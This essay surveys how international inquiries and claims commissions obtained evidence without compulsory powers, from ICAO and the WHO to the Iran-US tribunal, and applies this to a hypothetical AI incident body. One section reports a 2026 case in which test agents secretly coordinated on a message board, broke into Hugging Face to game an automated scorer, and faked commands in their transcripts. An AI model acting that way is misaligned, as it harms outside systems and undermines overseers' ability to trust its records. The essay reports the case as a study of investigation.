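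American prosecutors, who were also investigating, had the controller's testimony and recordings he had made in the control centre. They charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy. In June 2022, with the help of the US authorities, ICAO's team interviewed the controller by video link. He contradicted Belarus's account of the email and said that a man, whom the team could not identify, had been in the control centre and had a part in the warning.

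ICAO's investigators still did not treat the missing logs as proof that the first email had never existed. They wrote that if it had arrived, diverting to Minsk could have been a "tenable option". They could not establish who had opened the email account. But the Council, which consists of governments, condemned Belarus that July and concluded that the crew had received the false threat on the instructions of "senior government officials", as Pozirk's *ICAO Council finds 2021 Ryanair flight diversion by Belarus unlawful* reported.

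ICAO made good use of its power to request evidence, but it depended on Lithuanian, Swiss and American authorities that had compulsory powers, and on the controller leaving the country. An AI incident body might get similar help from a developer's former employees, but only if the right one happened to have left, kept something useful and wanted to talk.

### What China did not send

The WHO had more legal support when it looked for the origins of COVID-19 than ICAO did in either case. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every state, require governments to report certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them and to keep sending timely and detailed information. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO can also offer to help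 assess the situation on site, but if the state declines, the WHO's main recourse is to share what it already knows with other states. The regulations give the WHO no right to enter a country and set no penalty for states that don't comply.

In May 2020 the WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, asked the director-general to help identify the source of the COVID-19 virus, including through field missions. The WHO then had to agree terms with China, and these left much of the early research to Chinese scientists. A joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts worked in Wuhan for four weeks in January and February 2021. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said afterwards that the team had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases and received only a summary.

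The joint report of March 2021 rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team had visited laboratories in Wuhan and talked to their staff, but it had not audited their records, so the rating was firmer than the evidence justified. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. When the WHO proposed a second phase that July, with audits of laboratories in the area, China rejected the plan within days.

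In May 2021, an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's prior approval. The panel also wanted the WHO to have the power to investigate in any country, with short-notice access to sites, access to samples, and standing visas for its experts. Member states did not grant that right of access when they amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, or when they adopted a separate pandemic agreement in 2025. The 2025 agreement states that it does not give the WHO's secretariat any authority to direct or prescribe national laws. Governments had just lived through a pandemic with about seven million reported deaths, and they still would not agree in advance to admit inspectors. AI has done nothing comparable so far, so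 the same governments seem unlikely to give an AI incident body stronger powers, at least before a disaster.

In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence on the origin of COVID-19 pointed to a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but had received none of it.

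The group did have some data that had come out by accident. In early 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic sequences from swabs of the Huanan market in an international database, and foreign scientists downloaded them before they disappeared. Some swabs that tested positive for the virus also contained raccoon dog DNA, which supports the market theory but can't show that an animal was infected. Tedros complained that China should have shared the data three years earlier.

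### Iraq's own ledgers

Of these inquiries, the one into the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme came closest to the job an AI incident body would have, because it had to find out what thousands of private companies had done. The programme, which began in 1996, let Iraq sell oil despite sanctions and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods, through a bank account the UN controlled. After the American-led invasion of 2003, reports spread that Saddam Hussein's government had taken bribes on the contracts.

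In April 2004 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, appointed a committee of three led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Security Council welcomed the appointment in resolution 1538 and called on the occupation authorities, Iraq and all other states to cooperate. UN staff had to answer the committee's questions and could lose their jobs if they didn't. Nobody else had to answer, and the committee could not subpoena a company, a bank or a former official. Even within the UN it could not get every record, because Annan's chief of staff had approved shredding files the day after the Security Council adopted the resolution.

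The committee nevertheless reported in October 2005 that Iraq had received illicit payments on contracts with 2,253 of the roughly 3,600 companies that sold it goods, and with 139 companies that bought its oil. It put the total at about $1.8 billion. It could do this because Iraqi ministries had needed to keep track of who had paid and who still owed, and when the government fell, their records passed to people with no reason to protect the companies. The government had charged suppliers a fee for "after-sales service", usually 10% of the contract, and another for transport inside Iraq. The suppliers added the fees to their prices, so the UN unwittingly paid for the bribes from its account. Oil buyers paid a surcharge on each barrel, into bank accounts abroad or in cash at Iraqi embassies.

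Volcker's staff could then compare the Iraqi ministries' ledgers with the UN's copies of the contracts and with bank records. They also interviewed former Iraqi officials, some of them in custody. They wrote to companies before naming them and gave them a chance to reply, but a company that ignored the letter remained in the report. The committee had offered some witnesses confidentiality, which was threatened when a US congressional committee tried to subpoena one of Volcker's former investigators.

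The ledgers could show that money had reached Iraq on a company's contract but usually not who inside the company had known. Volcker's committee warned that an illicit payment on a contract did not prove that the company had made or authorised it, because an agent or a later buyer might have done so. AWB, the Australian wheat exporter, was the largest source of kickbacks, at more than $220 million, most of it paid through a Jordanian trucking company. AWB maintained that it had not known where the trucking fees ended up, and the committee left the question open. Australia then appointed a former judge, Terence Cole, who could compel AWB to produce documents and its staff to testify. In 2006 he found that AWB had knowingly concealed the payments and recommended that the authorities consider charges against twelve people.

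Volcker's method would suit some AI incidents better than others. An incident body could use the cloud company's and the health agency's logs as Volcker used the Iraqi ministries' ledgers, to catch a developer whose account contradicted them. But usually only the developer holds the reasoning transcripts and training records, and the body could only ask for those, as Volcker could only ask AWB for its internal messages.

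### Six days at OpenAI

An independent inquiry has already obtained such transcripts from a developer without any legal power. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and, unusually, the terms on which OpenAI gave access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to it.

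METR's inquiry was based on an agreement it made with OpenAI on 29 July. The agreement set seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The questions dealt with which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had run its own investigation. METR took no fee but accepted free model use from OpenAI that it valued at about $400,000.

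OpenAI gave the three investigators substantial access within those limits. They spent six days in its offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from a board that agents had used to write to one another when they were supposed to be isolated. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Outsiders with only Hugging Face's server logs could hardly have discovered this motive.

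OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the published report. As a safeguard, METR could use a statement at the front to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important without an agreed description. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report, and cut some of the context on how the main model had been trained and used. METR disclosed that cut, but a model's training and use are among the first things an investigator would want to know about when looking for the cause.

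There was also a good deal that METR could not check:

- It could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That ruled out repeating the task to see whether the behaviour recurred.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence that they weren't.
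- It could not rule out that agents had altered the evidence. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately faked, although every case METR found was small. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it.
- It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not confirm the claims in it.

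The volume of the evidence was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% or so of the attackers. They found that these agents made errors and interpreted the attacking agents' actions too charitably, and wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception. An incident body with subpoena power would face the same difficulty, and would need time, computing power and preferably another company's model as well as the legal right to the files.

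Wijk and colleagues wrote that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they had been conscious that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They said this had influenced some of their judgment calls, but they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader argued that legislators should consider requiring companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents, unless the companies voluntarily give outsiders the access that American air accident investigators get.

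Both reactions seem fair. METR had itself called in July for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI did more than it had to. It had planned a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a second draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. If OpenAI had declined, METR could only have reported that the transcripts were incomplete.

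## How claims commissions obtained evidence

A fact-finding commission can do little more than publish a suspect's refusal to answer. A claims commission, which states set up to decide compensation claims arising from past events, can also rule that someone must pay. Most claims commissions have had no more power to seize files than ICAO had in Minsk, but a government that ignored one could lose money as a result.

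In the three-state case, State C would seek compensation for rebuilding the health agency's servers, and the developer in State A would hold most of the evidence on whether it was at fault. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the opacity of AI systems puts claimants at a lasting disadvantage in obtaining evidence, and that liability law, which is mostly national, handles cross-border harm poorly. Tran describes proposals to presume that a high-risk AI system was defective unless its developer shows otherwise. Claims commissions faced the same imbalance long before AI, and two of the most recent ones start from a presumption that goes further than these proposals.

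### Oaths without summonses

Britain and the United States used the Jay Treaty of 1794 to settle quarrels left over from the American War of Independence. The treaty created two commissions to decide money claims. One, in Philadelphia, dealt with debts that Americans had owed British creditors since before the war. The other, in London, dealt with ships and cargoes that merchants had lost to illegal captures.

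Article 6 let the commissioners examine on oath "all such persons as shall come before them". They could also accept books, papers and written depositions in whatever form they thought fair. The oath gave them some protection against lies, but they could not use it to compel a witness to appear. The London commission still made more than 500 awards, partly because British prize courts had already examined many of the captures and kept records. The Philadelphia commission broke down in 1799, when its American members walked out in a dispute over the law, and Britain accepted a lump sum three years later.

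A later case shows how claimants who controlled the documents could mislead a commission. In 1875 the umpire of a US-Mexican commission, which relied on what the two sides chose to show it, awarded about $683,000 to the La Abra Silver Mining Company. The company claimed that Mexican officials had driven it from its mine. Mexico then obtained the company's own letter books, which suggested that it had abandoned the mine because the ore was poor. The U.S. secretary of state held back the rest of Mexico's payments, and in 1892 Congress sent the question of fraud to an American court. That court found the claim fraudulent, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1899.

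### Mr Parker's typewriters

The United States and Mexico created another commission by treaty in 1923. One of its first cases produced the standard statement of governments' duties to a tribunal that can't compel them. William Parker, an American who sold and repaired typewriters in Mexico City, claimed that the Mexican government owed him $39,090.05. Mexico replied that he hadn't proved the men who signed for his typewriters had authority to buy them. It offered no evidence about who the men were, although it could have found out from its own staff records far more easily than Parker could.

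In *William A. Parker (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), the commissioners of the General Claims Commission had no power to summon witnesses or order depositions, so they refused to apply the strict rules of evidence that national courts use. They said they would admit almost anything and then judge its weight. They also said a government had no right "merely to wait in silence" when it could reasonably speak. Both governments were "in honor bound" to disclose the facts they knew or could reasonably find out, whichever side those facts helped. If only one government knew of evidence that would probably affect the decision, and failed to produce it without explanation, the commission could take that failure into account.

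The commissioners held that once a claimant had established a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answers it, a government that had produced nothing could not demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But they rejected the argument that a claimant's evidence becomes conclusive when nobody rebuts it.

Even so, the same opinion shows the commission's weakness. Mexico's lawyer sent a telegram asserting that Parker had transferred the claim to a Mexican company, which could have put it outside the treaty, and the American lawyer sent one asserting that Parker had not. The General Claims Commission observed that the truth "may be readily and definitely established", but it could not establish the truth itself and had to ask the two lawyers to cooperate and file better evidence by July.

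### Black Tom and Kingsland

The best-known case of false evidence before a claims commission began with a fire in New York Harbor. In July 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War, munitions for Britain, France and Russia passed through a pier there called Black Tom. The historical first part of *The Black Tom Explosion* (Pika, Konrad and Ingenlath, 2025), a case study for law students, describes the disaster. A fire started shortly after midnight on 30 July, and at 2:08 a.m. the munitions exploded with a noise that people heard 100 miles away. The explosion killed at least four people and caused an estimated $20 million in damage. In January 1917 another fire destroyed a factory at Kingsland, New Jersey, where the Canadian Car and Foundry Company was making shells for Russia.

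The official investigators at Black Tom ruled out sabotage within a day or so. The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which ran the pier, soon had doubts. From November 1916 to April 1917 it paid a detective agency to follow Michael Kristoff, whom it suspected of setting the fire, and kept the agency's reports to itself. When Russia and others sued the railroad for their losses, it argued that the munitions had caught fire spontaneously, and in 1925 an American court ordered it to pay Russia $984,104.62 for failing to take proper care. By then the railroad had also sought compensation from Germany, claiming that German agents had blown up the pier.

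It made that request to the Mixed Claims Commission, which the United States and Germany had set up in 1922 to decide American war claims. Each government appointed a commissioner, and an umpire, always an American, decided when they disagreed. Pika and colleagues quote the commission's ruling that governments were "the real parties" before it. The American agent, the lawyer who represented the United States, controlled every claim and chose what to file. The railroad could draft arguments for him, but it was not a party, and the commission had no direct power over its files. When the agent submitted parts of the detectives' reports at a hearing in April 1929, nobody could question Kristoff, who had died.

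Germany was liable for damage in the neutral period only if its government or agents had caused it, so the United States had to prove that German agents had caused the fires. Germany relied on sworn statements in which people who had worked for it in America denied any part in the fires. In October 1930 the commission found that Germany had authorised a sabotage campaign in the United States and sent men to carry it out, but it dismissed the claims because it was not persuaded that those men had caused these two fires. The main witnesses for the United States were Paul Hilken, the campaign's paymaster, and Fred Herrmann, a saboteur. Both had confessed, but the commission called them "liars, not presumptive but proven" (Nelson, 2012, *The Explosion and the Testimony*).

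On Christmas Day 1930 Hilken searched his house in Baltimore for evidence to support his story and found a January 1917 issue of the magazine *Blue Book*. Herrmann had written him a message in it with lemon juice and pinpricks, referring to the "Jersey City Terminal" and asking for $25,000 to finance another attack. The American lawyers asked the commission to rehear the case. Owen Roberts, a Supreme Court justice who was by then the umpire, refused in December 1932. He was not satisfied that the message was genuine, and he held that even a tribunal with relaxed rules of evidence needed proof that reasonably led to liability.

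The American agent tried again to reopen the cases in May 1933, this time alleging that German witnesses had given false evidence and that some witnesses in America had colluded with Germany. The German chargé d'affaires in Washington, Leitner, replied in *The German Chargé (Leitner) to the Acting Secretary of State* that his government doubted that resuming the cases was legally possible or wise. The agreement of 1922 had no clause on reopening a decision, but in the Mixed Claims Commission's *Lehigh Valley Railroad Company & Others v. Germany* (1933), Roberts held that the commission had an inherent power to reopen one when fraud had misled it. Judges imply a power like this one, over a tribunal's own decisions, much more readily than a power over outsiders.

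### Two acts of Congress

While the cases were going on, Congress gave international commissions some of the power they lacked. Under an act of 3 July 1930, commission members could administer oaths and sign subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The act applied if the commission had been set up by agreement between the United States and another government and was hearing a claim in which the United States or its citizens had an interest. If someone ignored a subpoena, an American court could punish them for contempt.

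The 1930 act was awkward because Congress alone was enlarging the powers of the Mixed Claims Commission, which two governments had created. Congress avoided this difficulty in a second act, passed on 7 June 1933, about a month after the new petition, by leaving the commission out. The American agent could now apply directly to the federal court in the district where a witness lived or could be found. That court would issue the subpoena and the witness would testify there, so the power to compel came entirely from an American court. In 1964 Congress replaced both acts with a broader statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782.

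In the sabotage cases, the acts could reach a good deal of evidence because the fires, the railroad and several of the conspirators were in America. Neither act could reach German archives or Germans who had gone home. It's hard to tell how much the subpoenas contributed to the outcome, because Hilken brought in his magazine voluntarily, and both he and Herrmann had confessed before Congress passed the first act. The 1933 act also gave the American agent a power that the German agent did not have. A developer's home state might be less willing to lend its courts to a foreign claimant than Congress was to help its own country's lawyers.

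### The 1939 award

The commission reopened the cases in June 1936 and set aside its decision in Germany's favor. That year Germany's negotiators agreed to pay $40 million, but their government disavowed the deal, according to *Germany's Fraud* (Evening Post, 1939). The final hearings began in January 1939. The German commissioner, Victor Huecking, retired on 1 March, and Roberts and the American commissioner continued without him.

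On 15 June 1939 Roberts ruled that Germany had put false evidence before the commission. According to *Huge Damages*, a news agency report from Washington, he was convinced that this evidence had led to the earlier decisions against the claimants. After he threw it out, the remaining evidence was enough to hold Germany liable for both fires. In October the commission made 153 awards worth almost $50 million with interest. The railroad that had hidden its detectives' reports from the courts received about $9.9 million.

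Germany protested to the State Department, which refused to intervene. Germany could not stop the payments because the United States had seized German property during the war, and Congress had decided in 1928 to keep a fifth of it as security for the commission's awards. By 1939 the Treasury held about $24 million as security. The claimants succeeded 23 years after the explosion, but only because fraud was discovered and the United States already held the money.

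### Orders to produce documents

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal began work in The Hague in 1981, as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Iran and the United States each appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. Iran had to keep money in a security account to pay successful American claimants, starting with $1 billion of its frozen assets. Americans with claims of $250,000 or more could argue their own cases instead of leaving them to their government.

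The tribunal's rules let it require a party to produce documents by a set date, a power that the US-German agreement had not given the Mixed Claims Commission. If the party failed to do so without sufficient reason, the tribunal could decide the case on the evidence it had. The rules set no fine for refusal. In practice, the tribunal was cautious about these orders and generally expected the party asking to show that it had tried to get the documents itself. That was often hard for American companies, because many had abandoned their offices and files when their staff left Iran during the revolution.

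An American insurer, INA Corporation, benefited from the rule in 1985. Iran had nationalised an insurance company in which INA held a 20% stake, and argued that the company had been worth nothing. Because Iran had not produced documents the tribunal had ordered, the tribunal drew an inference against it on the company's value and awarded INA the amount it had paid for the shares, about $285,000.

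The tribunal could issue such orders to Iranian companies too, because the settlement defined Iran to include any entity its government controlled. A similar definition would not cover an independent developer like OpenAI. The tribunal also could not force anyone who was not a party to the case, such as a bank or a former employee, to give evidence.

### 2.7 million claims

The United Nations Compensation Commission had little need for Iraq's records. The Security Council created it in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, after declaring in resolution 687 that Iraq was liable for any direct loss. With liability settled, the commission had to check whether each claimant had suffered a loss, whether the invasion had directly caused it, and how much it was worth.

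The United Nations Compensation Commission received about 2.7 million claims, far too many to hear one by one. About 920,000 came from people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait, and each person or family could get a fixed sum between $2,500 and $8,000 by proving they had left within the right dates. The commission's staff checked these claims by computer against records of border crossings and evacuations. The largest group, about 1.7 million claims, was for individual losses of up to $100,000. For these, the panels accepted whatever documents a claimant could reasonably be expected to have, and used sampling and statistical methods to value the losses. Companies and governments with large claims had to supply detailed records.

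Iraq had a small part in this process. It received summary reports and could send comments, and in some large or complex cases the panels sent it the file and asked for a reply. But it could not contest each claim as a party, although a share of its oil revenue paid for all of them. It objected, with some reason. The commission awarded about $52 billion in total and made its last payment in 2022.

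An AI claims body could copy this approach after a large incident. If states agreed in advance that a developer was liable for whatever its agent did, victims would need to prove only that the agent was the developer's and that it had damaged their systems. State C could prove much of this from its own server logs, at least if the developer had admitted that the agent was its own. The approach works best when nobody needs to know why the harm occurred, but an incident body would exist to find that out.

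### The convention for Ukraine

European governments have chosen a similar design for claims against Russia. The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, signed in The Hague on 16 December 2025, covers damage since the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022. Under Article 3, the commission must treat Russia as responsible for the damage caused by its unlawful acts in or against Ukraine.

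The convention has no clause allowing the commission to summon witnesses or order anyone to produce documents. Article 10 leaves the "standards and requirements for evidence" to rules that the commission's Council, a group of nine to fifteen member states, will write and the full membership will approve. Those rules could set a low standard of proof or a generous presumption. But under the reasoning of the ICJ's 1996 opinion, they could not easily create a power to compel evidence from companies, since the member states have not agreed to one.

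The commission would get most of its evidence from claimants. It is due to take over the Register of Damage, an existing body that collects claims, including its digital platform and everything in it. Ukraine's justice minister said that the register had received almost 180,000 claims, according to sud.ua's *Denys Maslov*. With the Council's approval, the commission's director could also arrange to exchange evidence with national and international bodies. Members promise to "endeavour" to share information to prevent people being paid twice, and the panels that examine claims can ask for experts. The convention does not require private companies to supply anything.

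Russia could join at any time, but it would have to accept responsibility, agree to honour the commission's decisions on compensation and repay the members' costs. If it refused, the commission could still do its work, but payments might well be delayed. Members other than Russia don't have to fund the awards, and claimants can't enforce them in a member's courts unless that member's law expressly allows it.

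The convention was not in force in early December 2026. It needs ratification by 25 signatories, which must also account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed 40 signatories and eight ratifications at the end of August. In late November, Ukrainian foreign minister Andriy Sybiha said the commission needed thirteen more ratifications, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*. Even if all thirteen had arrived in December, the convention would not have entered into force until April 2027 because of the three-month waiting period.

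### What silence can prove

The rule the commissioners applied to Mexico in 1926 has become the usual substitute for compulsion. Lawyers call it an adverse inference: a finding of fact drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it controlled. International tribunals don't apply one fixed test, but they generally look for these conditions:

- The party that wants the inference has a prima facie case of its own. Silence can strengthen evidence, but it can't replace it.
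- The missing evidence probably exists, and the other party has it or could get it.
- The other party has had a fair chance to produce it and has no good reason for refusing.

The inference must also fit the rest of the evidence. If a government withholds its payroll, a tribunal may infer that a man was on it, but not that he accepted a bribe.

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or that Albania knew about them. In its April 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control could make direct proof impossible for the victim, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial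 evidence".

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence only if it left no room for reasonable doubt. The judges relied on evidence that Albania had watched the channel closely, and on naval experts who visited the coast and reported that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. By eleven votes to five, they found Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the British warships that struck them.

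In the same case, the court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October passage, which might have shown whether the ships had gone there to provoke Albania. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges wrote that they could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' conduct showed, and they found the passage lawful. Article 49 of the court's Statute lets it call for documents, but if a party refuses, the article provides only that the court takes "formal note". A developer's home state could cite national security to withhold a model's training records and hope for the same treatment.

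Adverse inference works reasonably well against a state that is a party, because the state has agreed to the proceedings and has something to lose. Roberts could discard Germany's evidence and order it to pay, and the Hague tribunal could do much the same to Iran. In both cases the other side already had access to the respondent's money. Britain had no such fund to draw on, and Albania didn't pay until the 1990s.

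Suppose State C brings a claim against State A before a commission like these. State C has its server logs and the developer's admission that the agent was its own, which would probably make a prima facie case about the break-in. It then asks for the agent's reasoning transcripts, and State A answers that a private company has them. State C could reply that the 1926 opinion obliged governments to disclose facts they could reasonably ascertain, and that State A could ascertain these through its own courts. But if State A has no law that lets it demand the transcripts, a commission may accept the excuse, so the inference would be weakest against the governments that regulate their developers least.

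An inference against the developer would be weaker still, because the developer is not a party, has promised the commission nothing and will not owe the award. The commission could write that the company had probably seen this behaviour in testing, and journalists and customers might take notice, but the finding would not be binding. The developer might prefer that to handing over records that could be used against it in later lawsuits. It might also have a legitimate reason for having no records, such as deleting users' data to protect their privacy. ICAO's investigators drew no firm inference even from Belarus's erased server logs, although Belarus had a much weaker justification for the missing data.

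An inference can establish who must pay without fully establishing what happened. The ICJ held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines. State C might likewise recover the cost of its servers and still not know where its files had gone, or whether the developer's next agent would break in again.

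## Treaties that rely on national law to compel witnesses and companies

State A could refuse to give a claims commission the agent's reasoning transcripts on the ground that no law let it demand them from the developer. A treaty can remove that excuse by requiring its members to pass such a law. An implementing law, as lawyers call it, is a national law that makes a treaty duty enforceable against people and companies inside a state.

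Under these treaties, evidence reaches the international body in four steps. State A ratifies a treaty that obliges it to make developers produce records. Its legislature passes a law that sets out who must produce what, and the penalty for refusing. A court or agency in State A then orders the developer to hand over the records, and State A sends them to the international body.

Any of these steps can fail. The legislature may do nothing for years, or pass a law narrower than the treaty. The agency may not want to embarrass a company the government is proud of, and confidentiality rules may keep the documents from leaving the country. The advantage is that a national court can fine the developer and jail its staff, which no claims commission could do.

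### Subpoenas for a border commission

Britain, acting for Canada, and the United States created the International Joint Commission in the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 to deal with the rivers and lakes along the border. Article XII allows the commission to take evidence on oath in any proceeding or inquiry within its jurisdiction. The two governments "agree to adopt such legislation as may be appropriate and necessary" to give it that power on each side of the border, to provide for subpoenas, and to compel witnesses to attend.

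Canada passed its implementing act in 1911. Under its rules of procedure, the commission applies to the courts of the country concerned to compel a witness or obtain papers, so a Canadian court would compel a witness in Ontario and an American court would compel one in Ohio. The power also covers inquiries in which the commission reports to the two governments without deciding anything, which is the kind of work an AI incident body would do.

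In 1928 the governments asked the commission to assess the damage from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which was sending sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley onto farms in Washington State. In 1931 the commission recommended that Canada pay $350,000. The farmers thought this was too little, and in 1935 the governments sent the dispute to arbitration. Scientists could measure much of the damage in the fields, so the inquiry depended less on the company's files than an inquiry into an AI agent would.

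Article IX lets either government refer a question to the commission, but by custom they do it together, so one government can block an inquiry before any subpoena is issued by not joining the request. Both countries have also had good reason to keep the system working, because each is upstream of the other in some places. AI developers, by contrast, are concentrated in a few states, and a country with no large developer has little to offer in return for a developer's records.

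### Warrants for chemical plants

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to adopt the measures it needs to carry out the convention, including criminal laws that bind people and companies on its territory. Members must also declare certain chemical plants and admit inspectors from the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention.

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the CWC Implementation Act until October 1998. The government then needed regulations to make companies declare their plants, and OPCW inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000. Many other members were slower. In 2003, six years after the convention entered into force, fewer than half had passed legislation that covered everything it required, so the members adopted an action plan to help the rest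 catch up.

American inspectors, let alone foreign ones, normally can't enter a private plant without permission. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the back rooms of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business whose owner had turned him away. A judge could issue an administrative warrant without suspicion of an offence if the agency had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

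The 1998 act sets out a procedure for applying that ruling. The government first asks the plant's owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government applies to a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must, among other things, show that the convention covers the plant and explain how the inspectors selected it. For a challenge inspection, which one member demands because it suspects another of cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

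Once a warrant is issued, obstructing the inspection is unlawful. The act sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, counting each day as a separate violation, and a prison term of up to a year for anyone who knowingly obstructs. A large AI developer could pay $25,000 a day indefinitely, so the threat of prison would probably do more to make it release its records.

Congress also gave the OPCW less authority than the convention did. The act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids anyone to send samples from an American inspection to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on American laboratories even when they distrusted the American government. A similar law for AI might let foreign investigators read a model's reasoning transcripts in a government office in Washington but not copy them, or let them run the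 model only on American machines. Either arrangement would still be much better than a summary by the developer.

National judges then decide what the implementing law covers. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Pennsylvania woman who had put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The act's ban closely follows the convention's wording and seemed to cover what she did, but six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant it to apply to a local assault. The other three thought it did apply, but would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds. The OPCW had no say in the case. A developer fighting an order for its training records could likewise argue that Congress had not meant the law to go that far.

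### Investigators who work for a government

In aviation and shipping, states do most of the investigating, and treaties specify the powers their investigators must have. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention puts the state where an aircraft crashes in charge of the inquiry. That state's lead investigator must have unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material, including the flight recorders and air traffic records. Other states must hand over any relevant information they have when the investigating state asks for it. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses.

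The Casualty Investigation Code of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is more explicit about national law. Since 2010 it has required states to ensure that their laws let marine investigators board a ship, interview the master, the crew and anyone else involved, and obtain evidence. A treaty on AI incidents could adapt this requirement with few changes, replacing the ship with the developer's premises and computer systems.

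The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency for both kinds of accident, can subpoena witnesses and records. But two months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not given the agency the names of the 25 workers on the crew that handled such panels. Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards. It said it had no record of the work on the panel and believed nobody had made one, and it had recorded over the factory's security footage. A subpoena would not have helped with the missing record or the footage. An implementing law for AI would therefore need to require developers to keep agent logs and old model versions for a set period, as well as to produce them.

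Under a treaty modelled on Annex 13, State C could lead the inquiry into the break-in at its health agency because the harm happened there, and State A, as the state of design, would send a representative. But the agent in the example left only traces on State C's servers. Aircraft investigators usually have the wreckage in their own country. Ship investigators may have similar access. When the Singapore-flagged container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, American investigators could board it, take its recorder and interview the crew in the harbour.

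For the rest, State C would have to ask State A's investigators to use their own powers, and a state's duty to share the information it has does not clearly require it to obtain more from a company. States can also opt out of parts of Annex 13. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference and apply its own rule.

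A worse weakness of this model appeared in Belarus in 2021, when the government whose officials were under suspicion also controlled the witnesses and the server logs. The incident body would face the same problem if State A's own military or intelligence service had been running the agent.

### Why American courts may want a statute

Because many large developers are American, it matters whether a US court would enforce a treaty that Congress had not turned into a statute. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but US courts can directly apply only some of them, called self-executing treaties. The others bind the government only internationally until Congress passes a law to implement them.

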